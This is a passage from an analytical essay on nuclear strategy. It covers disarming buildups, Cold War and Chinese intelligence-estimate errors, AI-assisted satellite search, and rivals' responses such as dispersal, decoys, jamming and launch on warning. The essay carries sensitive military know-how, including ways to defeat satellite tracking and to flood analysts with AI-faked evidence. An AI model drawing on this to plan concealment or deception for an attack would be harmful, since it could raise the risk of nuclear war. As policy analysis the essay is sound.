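There would be physical clues too. A working orbital data centre has customers and turns nearly all the electricity from its solar panels into heat, which other satellites can measure. Warheads need guards and special handling before launch. The attacker could make these clues harder to find by hiding a few armed satellites among many genuine data centres. An inspection satellite that visited one each week would need 19 years to inspect a thousand, which is a good reason to doubt that the confident American judgement of 1966 still holds.

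### Ordinary forces and the security dilemma

Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but identifying one does not reveal which submarines it will hunt. The aircraft and sonar that protect aircraft carriers and merchant ships from attack submarines could also find missile submarines. Long-range precision missiles can destroy airfields in a conventional war or mobile launchers in a disarming attack. Missile defences can protect a city from a small attack or intercept retaliation from what is left of a large arsenal after a disarming strike. Drones are widely used to scout and strike on modern battlefields, and in June 2025 they were also used to attack Russia's bombers.

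These overlaps create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself leave another less safe. When the second state responds, the first sees new evidence of a threat. In an American example published by Brookings (2019), advocates of damage limitation believe that being able to reduce losses in a nuclear war could deter China from starting even a conventional war and would strengthen the American position in a crisis. This is probably why the United States feels threatened when China makes its nuclear forces harder to destroy.

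A government could want part of a disarming capability without planning to attack. Its rival might judge that intention correctly and still be in danger, because a later government could use the same hardware to attack.

Rivals cannot always infer a force's purpose from its size either. In Lair and colleagues' model, a shield against four fast North Korean missiles needs nearly as many orbiting interceptors as a shield against 16 ordinary missiles from a submarine. The interceptors' orbits would be more informative, because only a shield against Russian submarines would have to cover the Arctic. Any country with space-tracking radars can measure these orbits, although a government could justify wide coverage as insurance against accidental launches.

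### When a conventional war threatens nuclear forces

*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge 2017) considers a war over Taiwan in which the United States tries to defeat only China's conventional forces. American attacks on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems could also weaken China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might reasonably fear that this was the aim, and might regard limited nuclear use as their least bad option. In a 2018 essay based on the article, reprinted in Majalla as *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, Talmadge calls the loss of some Chinese nuclear capabilities "all but guaranteed" if the United States fought as it had for the previous 30 years.

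Talmadge thinks China's land-based intercontinental missiles would probably be safe from direct attack because their brigades are far from Taiwan and the command system has backups, according to Leveringhaus (2017) in *Article Review 85*. Missile submarines are more exposed, because attacks on ports and coastal communications could leave them cut off and unprotected. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) adds that foreign forces, including uncrewed ones, could track and attack the submarines outside Chinese territory without using a nuclear weapon.

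Talmadge thinks Chinese leaders' beliefs would matter more than what the United States could actually destroy. Leveringhaus agrees but finds the evidence thin, since it comes from strategists and retired officers rather than the people who would decide. For *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) studied Chinese sources and interviewed Chinese experts, and found doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started. This implies that Chinese leaders would avoid even limited nuclear use, though they might still feel unsafe.

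Warning and command systems cause similar confusion. According to War on the Rocks, American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks and also trigger defences against conventional missiles. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) describes such nuclear and conventional functions as entangled. He uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on a shared system that is meant to weaken conventional operations but also damages nuclear command.

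Acton expects the problem to grow as states field long-range hypersonic weapons. Ground radars would hardly detect these weapons, so early-warning satellites would become the best way to spot them, which would make the satellites targets in conventional war. A state could then buy anti-satellite weapons for use in a conventional war, and the same weapons could disable its rival's early warning before a nuclear strike.

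The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* takes a more relaxed view. States have attacked systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons without causing a nuclear war. The attack on Russia's bombers is one example. Mixing the two kinds of weapon can also help the defender, because an attacker cannot be sure how many nuclear targets there are. But none of those attacks threatened to destroy a large nuclear arsenal, so they are weak evidence about a buildup that would.

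Acton's simplest remedy is to make officers aware that an attack on shared systems may have a conventional motive. That would reduce the risk of a nuclear response to a misunderstanding, but it would also make it easier for officers to mistake the opening moves of a real disarming attack for conventional operations, particularly if the attack began under cover of a conventional war.

### How China and Russia read American programmes

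On 8 May 2025, a little over three months after President Trump ordered Golden Dome, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement describing almost exactly the attack that a disarming buildup would make possible (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2025). Precise conventional weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, would strike first, and missile defences would then stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Xi and Putin also object to missiles stationed near their territory and condemn the use of commercial satellites in other countries' wars.

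That was about two years before Golden Dome's first prototype interceptors were due to fly. Liang (2025) notes in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* that the two countries had briefly warned in 2019 that American missile defences would harm strategic stability, but that their 2025 statement was much longer and more specific.

China and Russia returned to the subject in May 2026, days after talks between Xi and Trump. They said the US Golden Dome project threatened strategic stability, Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. They also condemned preparations for missile strikes meant to "decapitate and disarm the enemy" (Faulconbridge, 2026). China endorsed keeping the limits on strategic weapons from New START, a treaty that had expired in February (OSW, 2026).

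The tone was calmer in November, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their four-point declaration, published as China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention Golden Dome. It also contains no steps for limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons".

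Public accusations are poor evidence of what leaders privately believe. China and Russia benefit from blaming the United States for an arms race, and might have complained about a much smaller shield. But their statements do show that both governments already understand how precise strikes and missile defences could work together. It is harder for them to judge when a programme they have criticised for years has become an immediate danger.

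### Which mistake is likelier?

A rival can mistake a real preparation for modernisation, or modernisation for preparation. Suppose its analysts start with a 5% belief that a buildup is aimed at disarming them. They then see new radar satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, which they would expect in 90% of real preparations but also in 50% of ordinary modernisations. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to

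(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 9%

A sign that appeared in only 5% of ordinary modernisations, such as thousands of listening devices in a remote patrol area, would raise the probability that the buildup is meant for a disarming strike to 49%.

Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on the stakes. If p is the probability of a real preparation, L the loss that an answer would prevent and C the cost of the answer, a government trying to minimise its expected losses should act when

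p × L > C

If the loss is 100 times the cost of responding, the threshold is 1%, and the government should have acted before it saw any of the new hardware. If the response is so expensive or dangerous that the loss is only five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and the government should wait for better evidence. Ambiguity therefore delays expensive or dangerous responses much more than cheap, safe ones.

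Military planners usually prepare for what a rival could do, whatever they think it intends. They are therefore more likely to raise a false alarm, as the Soviets did over the Space Shuttle, than to miss real preparations. Worst-case planning can also limit the damage when a state does miss something. Russian officers who already assumed that American missiles could destroy their silos had less to lose from overlooking the W76 fuze.

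China may be doing something similar. It was building its new silo fields by 2021, four years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. Analysts disagree about the motive, but if the silos are partly insurance against a future American disarming capability, China began part of its response before the programme it now criticises. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* reports that China also says it is improving its early warning and "rapid response". The Chinese policy paper does not confirm American claims that China is preparing to launch its silo missiles on warning.

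Worst-case planning has gaps, though. Leaders who have heard the same warning since 2019 may pay less attention when it becomes true. No state can afford to prepare for everything, and Russia, with a smaller economy and little AI industry, would have to choose which threats to plan for. Planners are also more likely to prepare for forces that already worry them, such as missile defences and precision missiles, than for a cable company's new equipment or software that searches commercial images.

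Rivals tend to respond even to ordinary military modernisation, so an attacker would gain more time by hiding parts of its buildup in civilian industry than by presenting it as modernisation. Satellites and communications are easier to hide this way than the rest of the force. Interceptors have no civilian version, and a fleet large enough to follow every missile submarine would have to enter waters that the rival watches closely.

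## How well intelligence services have detected and measured rival buildups

To respond to a buildup in time, a rival has to notice it and judge how large it will become. The United States has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts of Soviet forces, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. American agencies usually noticed large weapons programmes early, but their forecasts of how many weapons these programmes would produce were often wrong by a factor of two or more, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

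### Too many bombers, then too many missiles

The Soviet Union first showed the Bison, a long-range jet bomber, at its 1954 May Day parade. At a display the next year, the same ten Bisons, probably all that existed, apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Some aircraft are always out of service, so analysts concluded that there might be 40 in all.

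American forecasts in 1955–57 predicted a Soviet force of 700–800 heavy bombers, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. The error came partly from the air display and partly from analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders would want a large bomber force, since missiles were not ready and bombers were the main way to reach the United States. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began photographing the Soviet Union in 1956, and its pictures of aircraft factories helped the CIA bring the forecasts close to the actual numbers by 1958.

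By then a bigger scare had started over Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. American agencies had expected the first missiles to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

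*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) attributes this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis and Soviet boasting, along with the real success of the tests. Radar stations near the Soviet border could track test flights but revealed little about how many missiles the factories were making. Air Force analysts took a long pause in testing in 1958–59 as a sign that the missile was finished and already going into service. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical trouble. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites settled the argument in 1961.

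The agencies underestimated the weapons aimed at Europe and Asia while overestimating the ones that could hit America. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, but by mid-1964 it had 709. Garthoff attributes this to analysts' assumption that Soviet planners shared American priorities. China and Russia could make the same kind of mistake about an American buildup if they watched only for the forces they would build themselves.

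### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

In the 1960s American forecasters began underestimating Soviet forces rather than overestimating them. In October 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400–700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371 by then.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested whether this was an isolated mistake. He collected all 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the US defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onward, and compared each predicted range with the number the Soviet Union deployed. The bottom of the range never exceeded the real number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and even the top reached it only nine times.

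Wohlstetter also separated launchers already under construction from those the Soviet Union had yet to start. Estimates of how many launchers under construction would be ready were very accurate, on average 3% too low for land-based missiles and 2% too high for submarine missiles. Forecasts for launchers not yet started were much too low. The Soviet Union added about three times as many of these for land-based missiles as the midpoint forecasts implied, and twice as many for submarine missiles.

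He thought embarrassment over the missile gap had led forecasters to overcorrect. Many also believed that a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of winter weather or a change of model, officials and advisers took the pause as a sign that the programme was ending.

The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64*, the interagency forecast for 1964, gave another reason to expect Soviet restraint. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders apparently recognised that the United States "would detect and match or overmatch" any attempt to catch up. A similar argument holds that a disarming buildup would fail because rivals would see it and respond. Analysts who find that argument convincing may be slow to believe that another government is attempting such a buildup.

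Wohlstetter's evidence is strong on the 1960s but doesn't show that intelligence services usually underestimate. His series starts just after the worst overestimates, and its 51 predictions come from about ten annual statements, so they are far from independent. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* agrees that the agencies underestimated Soviet missiles, but notes that the error was a much smaller share of the force than in the 1950s. In the late 1960s the agencies also made at least one very high forecast, that the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles. A treaty later limited each side to 100. Wohlstetter himself believed that officials sometimes overestimated, sometimes underestimated, and sometimes got it right.

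### Team B and the next overcorrection

By the mid-1970s the low forecasts had become a political issue. A presidential advisory board thought the CIA was still underestimating Soviet progress, and in 1976 the agency let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, review the same intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* examined how the exercise was run but took no position on which estimates were correct.

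Team B accused the agencies of paying too little attention to what Soviet leaders wanted. The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, found that criticism "close to the mark", but said Team B's report lacked documentation and that its charge of constant underestimation was too simple. Some of Team B's reasoning was also impossible to disprove. For example, it found no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one already.

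The critics had a good case about the 1960s, but by 1976 the United States was overestimating again. Pavel Podvig (2008) concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the United States seriously overrated the Soviet land-based missile force of the 1970s. He writes that some projections had the Soviet Union reaching 14,000 warheads on those missiles by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union declared 6,612 in 1990, when the two sides exchanged figures for the START treaty.

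Intentions were even harder to judge. In 1962 American intelligence agencies unanimously concluded that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. U-2 aircraft then photographed the missile sites before crews could finish them. Before the Soviet interventions in Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, American analysts watched the troops gather but could not tell whether they would invade.

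### Warheads and germs

Satellites can count silos, bombers and submarines, but nuclear warheads are harder to count because they are small and sit in bunkers. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. That was 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. He also said Russia had more than twice as much highly enriched uranium as commonly estimated.

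Even the corrected number is uncertain, since the Carnegie Endowment (2005) later put the peak at a little over 40,700. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2023* (2024), the last official American estimate of Russia's total, from 2012, ranged from 4,000 to 6,500, with the high end more than 60% above the low end.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was harder to measure than the warheads because much of it looked like civilian medicine. In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning such weapons, but it secretly expanded its work on them through institutes that also did ordinary pharmaceutical research. American officials suspected several sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

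Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then it had employed tens of thousands of people for well over a decade. A disarming force could not be hidden so completely, because its satellites, interceptors and undersea vehicles have to leave the factory. But the case suggests that rivals could miss work done indoors, such as building guidance systems, stockpiling parts or training software to find mobile launchers.

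### China's silos in the desert

In June 2021 two researchers outside government, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, announced that China was building about 120 missile silos near Yumen, in the Gansu desert. Eveleth found the sites after weeks of studying commercial satellite images, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that the two recognized the large shelters covering the construction because they had seen the same kind at a missile training area.

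Work had begun in March 2020, about 15 months before the announcement, but most of it started after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth at first missed the earlier construction. Analysts found a second field, near Hami, only about four months after work began there in March 2021, as the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported. By then they knew what to look for. A third field soon followed.

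The discovery depended on Planet's near-daily images of wide areas. A high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering all of China once would take more than 120,000 of them. Researchers could use Planet's images to find the shelters, then look at selected places in more detail.

American intelligence may have known about the silos before the public did. The Pentagon had reported since 2018 that China seemed to be considering silos for its newest long-range missile. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China's leaders had already decided the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16, about five years before the public learned of the silo fields.

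Finding the silos did not reveal how many missiles they would hold. Lewis suspected China might move a small number of missiles among many silos, as the United States once planned with its MX missile, while Eveleth was neutral. The number of missiles in the silos was still unclear in 2026. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several companies and saw no widespread loading. To match the Pentagon's total of more than 600 Chinese warheads, they have to assign up to 160 to the new silos, about a quarter of the arsenal.

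Analysts can also learn little from photographs about whether a silo works. In spring 2024, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. They think crews were repairing faulty lids, but they made the connection only because news reports had described American intelligence about corruption in China's missile forces.

American forecasts of the Chinese arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated the arsenal in the low 200s and predicted it would at least double within a decade. Two years later it announced that China had passed 400.

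Since 2021 the Pentagon has forecast that China will have about 1,000 warheads or more by 2030. In 2022 it also forecast 1,500 by 2035, but it has since dropped that figure, and in 2025 it reported that production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth of 2019–23 into the future.

### What watchers tend to get right

| Subject | Estimate made | Estimate | Later figure |
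|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers | 1955–57 | 700–800 | 150 at most, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Soviet shorter-range missile launchers | 1960 | 250 | 709 in mid-1964 |
| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, mid-1970 | 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Warheads on Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles, mid-1980s | 1970s | Up to 14,000 | 6,612 in 1990 |
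| All Soviet warheads, 1986 | Before 1993 | About 33,000 | 40,700–45,000 |
| Chinese warheads, 1994 | 1984 | More than 800 | Still in the low 200s in 2020 |
| Chinese warheads, 2020 | 1999 | More than 460 | Low 200s |
| Chinese warheads, 2030 | 2020 | At least double the low 200s | Over 400 by 2022 |

Some of the later figures are themselves estimates. Zhang, for example, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, well above the Pentagon's 2020 estimate in the low 200s.

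Once satellites were available, analysts usually found large fixed objects within months or a year or two, and counted them well. They were much worse at forecasting how many a rival would build next, judging how well the weapons worked, and determining what was inside a closed building. One mistake also tended to lead to another. Wohlstetter points out that even the missile gap was partly a reaction to the agencies' earlier mistake of expecting the first Soviet missile test to come later than it did.

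All of these cases involve the United States watching more secretive countries. In the scenario that most worries China and Russia, they would be watching the United States, which publishes budgets, contracts and congressional testimony. They should find it easier to learn what Washington plans to build. This openness would help them less in judging whether it worked, because American companies and officials have reasons to exaggerate.

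### Automated search and its limits

AI can greatly reduce the time analysts spend looking at empty ground. *Rapid Broad Area Search and Detection of Chinese Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test in which software trained on images of Chinese air defence sites searched about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China. People then checked only the places it picked out, which covered roughly 135 square kilometres. The whole search took about 42 minutes, some 80 times faster than people working alone, and found about 90% of the sites, a similar share to what people found. Image software has improved a great deal since then.

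Searching a whole country is harder because real sites are rare. If software divided China into 9.6 million squares, each a kilometre across, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise about 9,600 false alarms. Even if it found all 350 or so new silos, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged only one square in 100,000, it would raise about 96 false alarms, and nearly 80% of its alarms would be real. More capable AI could get closer to the lower error rate by checking each alarm against older images, roads, power lines and other evidence, as a human analyst would.

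The software in the 2017 test also had examples to learn from, whereas nobody has photographs of a factory for 100,000 orbital interceptors. A rival could instead set its software to flag anything new. That works well in an empty desert, but it would work less well in a country where robots were building factories everywhere, because nearly all of the new buildings would be civilian.

An attacker could try to hide its sites under covers, but these can attract attention. The shelters at Yumen revealed the silos beneath them. Decoys also do little for an attacker who wants its buildup to go unnoticed, because they make it look bigger. They are more useful to a defender who wants an enemy to waste warheads on empty sites. In the 1980s China reportedly dug shallow holes that looked like silos, and the American MX plan called for 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles.

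An attacker would do better to flood analysts with false signs pointing somewhere else. AI makes it very cheap to fake procurement records, leaked documents and social media posts. The attacker could also put up real buildings with misleading features. If it built nine fake sites for every real one, and a rival's software rejected 90% of the fakes while keeping 90% of the real sites, half of the remaining sites would still be fake. The rival could investigate those more closely, but that would take time.

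Rivals may also lose access to commercial images just as an American buildup accelerates, because the US government can restrict what American imaging companies such as Planet collect or sell. China would still have its own satellites, but a smaller nuclear power might lose much of its ability to monitor the buildup.

### If the buildup doubles every year

The Soviet missile force once grew at about this speed, from 340 intercontinental missile launchers in October 1966 to 720 a year later. The American defence secretary reported both numbers in January 1968, so the government could see the growth. But he predicted that it would slow down, and his forecast for 1972 was far too low.

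A forecast that assumes the current pace will continue would also be far too low. Suppose a factory system makes 100 interceptors in its first year and doubles its output every year after that. By the end of the second year it has made 300. A rival that expects another 200 a year will forecast 900 by the end of the fifth year, but the real total will be 3,100, with more than half made in the final year.

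Old information also becomes misleading faster when a force is growing quickly. If a force doubles every year, a six-month-old count includes about 71% of it. A 15-month-old count, as old as the delay in announcing the Yumen silos, includes only 42%.

The same percentage underestimate puts an intelligence service fewer years behind when a force is growing faster. A service that underestimates a force by half is one doubling behind. China's arsenal recently took about five years to double, so that error would put an estimate of it about five years behind. If a force doubles every year, the same error puts the estimate only one year behind. But in a buildup of three to five years, losing one year could decide whether the response is ready.

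Faster construction would also weaken the method that worked best in Wohlstetter's study. Soviet silos took about 18 months to finish, so analysts could count the unfinished ones and say how many missiles would be ready 18 months later. If robots finished a site in six months, analysts could use this method to forecast only six months ahead.

A rival would therefore have to watch what comes before the weapons, including new factories, power lines and machine tool orders. U-2 photographs of aircraft plants similarly corrected estimates of the bomber gap. But factory size shows roughly how much a state could make, which may be more than it is making. For two years, the General Dynamics shell plant in Texas looked like a major addition to American output but produced no shell bodies. A rival that planned around capacity would sometimes respond to weapons that never arrived, as the United States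 did during the missile gap. If it instead waited for the weapons themselves to appear, most of them could arrive within a year.

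## Answers that take hours to months: dispersal, higher alert and launch on warning

A rival's quickest answers to a buildup take between a few minutes and a few months, because they use forces it already has.

| Answer | Rough time needed | What it changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering crews to launch on warning | Minutes to hours, if the sensors and procedures exist | Silos may be empty when its warheads arrive |
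| Driving mobile launchers out of garrison | Hours | It has to search for them |
| Arming bombers and spreading them out | Hours to days | More airfields to hit, and some aircraft may be in the air |
| Sending submarines to sea | Days if they are ready to sail, months if they are under repair | More submarines to find at the same time |
| Setting up netting, decoys and jammers | Days to months | Fewer sightings it can trust |

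### Leaving port and garrison

One warhead on a naval base can destroy every submarine in port, so in peacetime an attacker has to hunt only the few at sea. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of sinking each submarine would have a 90% chance of sinking all of them if two were at sea, but only a 66% chance if eight were.

Bombers gain less from dispersal. Spreading Russia's 60 or so bombers over 20 airfields would give the attacker at most 20 places to hit, which is few for a state with more than a thousand warheads. Crews waiting beside armed aircraft might take off in time, but only with warning.

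Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that dispersal can itself be dangerous, because a state that sees its rival preparing to disperse might strike before the forces get away, especially if it already thinks war is coming. Optical satellites would often miss such preparations. Weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases show that all four were clear and in daylight at the same time for only 64 hours in 2021. But a rival facing a large constellation of radar satellites should assume that the attacker will see its forces leave, so it would do better to send them out gradually, as part of ordinary training, than all at once in a crisis.

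### How quickly a launcher becomes hard to find

Once a mobile launcher leaves its garrison unobserved, the area it could be in is at most

area = π × (speed × time)²

The speeds in the table are averages in a straight line, so they allow for bends and stops.

| Time since leaving | Area at 20 km/h (square km) | Area at 40 km/h (square km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,300 | 5,000 |
| 3 hours | 11,000 | 45,000 |
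| 6 hours | 45,000 | 180,000 |
| 12 hours | 180,000 | 720,000 |

Suppose one warhead could destroy any launcher within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. To be sure of hitting a single launcher at the slower speed, the attacker would need about 45 warheads after one hour, 400 after three hours and 1,600 after six. The United States had fewer than 1,600 warheads on all its submarines and land-based missiles in 2017.

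Real launchers need roads and strong bridges, so they can use only part of the circle. If AI ruled out nine-tenths of the area, the attacker would need 160 warheads after six hours instead of 1,600. The launcher would have to keep moving for about 19 hours before the attacker needed 1,600 again. A new sighting helps the attacker even more, because it shrinks the circle to almost nothing. Most of the defender's countermeasures therefore aim to prevent sightings or make them unreliable.

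### Netting, decoys and jammers

The most detailed work on these countermeasures is by MacDonald, whose 2021 thesis found that cheap ones could defeat a radar constellation. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that earlier studies implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. Simple changes in how crews operate would be enough to protect the launchers today, and technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future.

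The simplest countermeasures are the netting and decoys that Nikita Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours. If each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, an attacker would have to follow 1,000 vehicles and could not be sure that the launchers it had found were real.

Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme in the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile in a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Designing such a vehicle takes years, but faking radio signals is quicker. A defender could set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one and use AI to make their transmissions convincing.

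A defender can also interfere with the satellites. The Department of Defense judges in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that China is probably developing jammers specifically against radar satellites. China can already disrupt satellites with lasers and destroy those in low orbit with missiles. Jamming suits a long buildup better than shooting satellites down, because it is reversible and leaves no debris. But jamming only the places where launchers were hiding would reveal them, so China would have to jam many other places too.

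Cheaper satellites do less to offset these countermeasures than you would expect from their prices. A small commercial radar satellite costs $5–10 million, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the designs the Congressional Budget Office studied in 2007. But by Fetter and Sankaran's figures, the small satellite covers ground about 100 times more slowly. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total.

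It is less clear whether MacDonald's conclusions would hold against an attacker with much better AI. Crude decoys might not work for long, since software could compare their heat, tyre tracks and routines with those of real launchers. Better software would help less against a tunnel or a well-made cover, which keeps the signal from reaching the sensor. The defender can also keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the attacker would then face them for the first time in a nuclear war, with little chance to correct its software's errors.

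### Launch on warning

Missiles in silos cannot be hidden, but their crews can fire them before the incoming warheads land. This is called launch on warning. It requires satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radars that confirm where the missiles are heading, leaders who can be reached within minutes, and missiles that already carry their warheads and can be fired almost at once.

The United States assembled these pieces over about two decades. In the early 1960s it built radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that gave about 15 minutes' warning, and it deployed Minuteman missiles, whose solid fuel let crews fire them within minutes of an order. Satellites added in the early 1970s could detect a launch soon after it happened. By the late 1970s American war plans included an option to launch under attack. The Soviet Union had a similar capability by roughly the early 1980s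 and put its first regular system of warning satellites on duty in 1982. A state can therefore adopt launch on warning quickly only if it put most of these pieces in place years earlier.

Launch on warning could ruin an attacker's plans for missile defence. In Lair and colleagues' model, stopping the missiles from one Chinese silo field takes about four times as many orbiting interceptors as stopping those from one submarine. An attacker with only enough interceptors to stop one surviving submarine's missiles would have far too few if China launched its silo missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived.

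Whether missiles could be launched before their silos were hit depends on where the attack came from. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. Pimpale assumes that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. If the alarm took four minutes to reach them, about 11 minutes would remain to send the order and launch. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker instead uses submarines near the coast or weapons already in orbit, which could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, so the first warheads would land before leaders had decided how to respond.

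A cyberattack, or an attack made to look like another country's, could slow them further. The defender could save time by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a launch, but that would leave less chance to question the evidence if it were wrong.

### China's early-warning counterstrike

The Pentagon calls China's version of launch on warning an "early warning counterstrike". Its 2025 report says China probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and will likely keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

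China launched two more satellites in 2024 and early 2025 that probably carry infrared sensors. According to the Pentagon, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack. In December 2024, Chinese crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in a real counterstrike.

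Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon's 2025 report was the first in its series to detail how well China's warning system works. If those details are right, China is copying the American and Russian practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor before retaliating. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads is. This reading is sensible because extra warheads alone would not let China fire any sooner.

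Even if China has loaded as many of its new silos as the Pentagon thinks, most of the missiles in them probably lack warheads, because China seems to store nearly all of its warheads separately. If so, China could launch those missiles on warning only after a period of tension had given it time to fit the warheads. The Pentagon says the missiles are very likely meant for an early-warning counterstrike, but its case is weak on whether they are ready to fire.

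China has not confirmed any of this. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first and kept its arsenal at the minimum it needed, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). That promise does not rule out launch on warning, which responds to an attack already under way, but China would break the promise by accident if it launched on a false alarm.

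China does have a motive to launch early, because a state has more reason to do so when it no longer trusts that its missiles are hidden. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike the country's missiles.

### If the leaders are dead

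An attacker might try to prevent retaliation by killing the people who can order it. One protection is delegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the leadership. President Eisenhower approved this for some American commanders in the late 1950s.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was a more elaborate backup. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the high command had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missile forces. Although the system's nickname, Dead Hand, suggests that it was fully automatic, by most accounts the crew had to take the final step.

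Perimeter could make launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to act on an uncertain alarm. But Perimeter would be useless if the attack had destroyed the missiles, and a disarming attacker would aim to destroy them. Delegation also creates risks in peacetime. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that passing launch authority to lower levels increases the risk of an accident, as does making mobile launchers drive faster.

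### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked with the radar and satellite stations and found that none had detected missiles.

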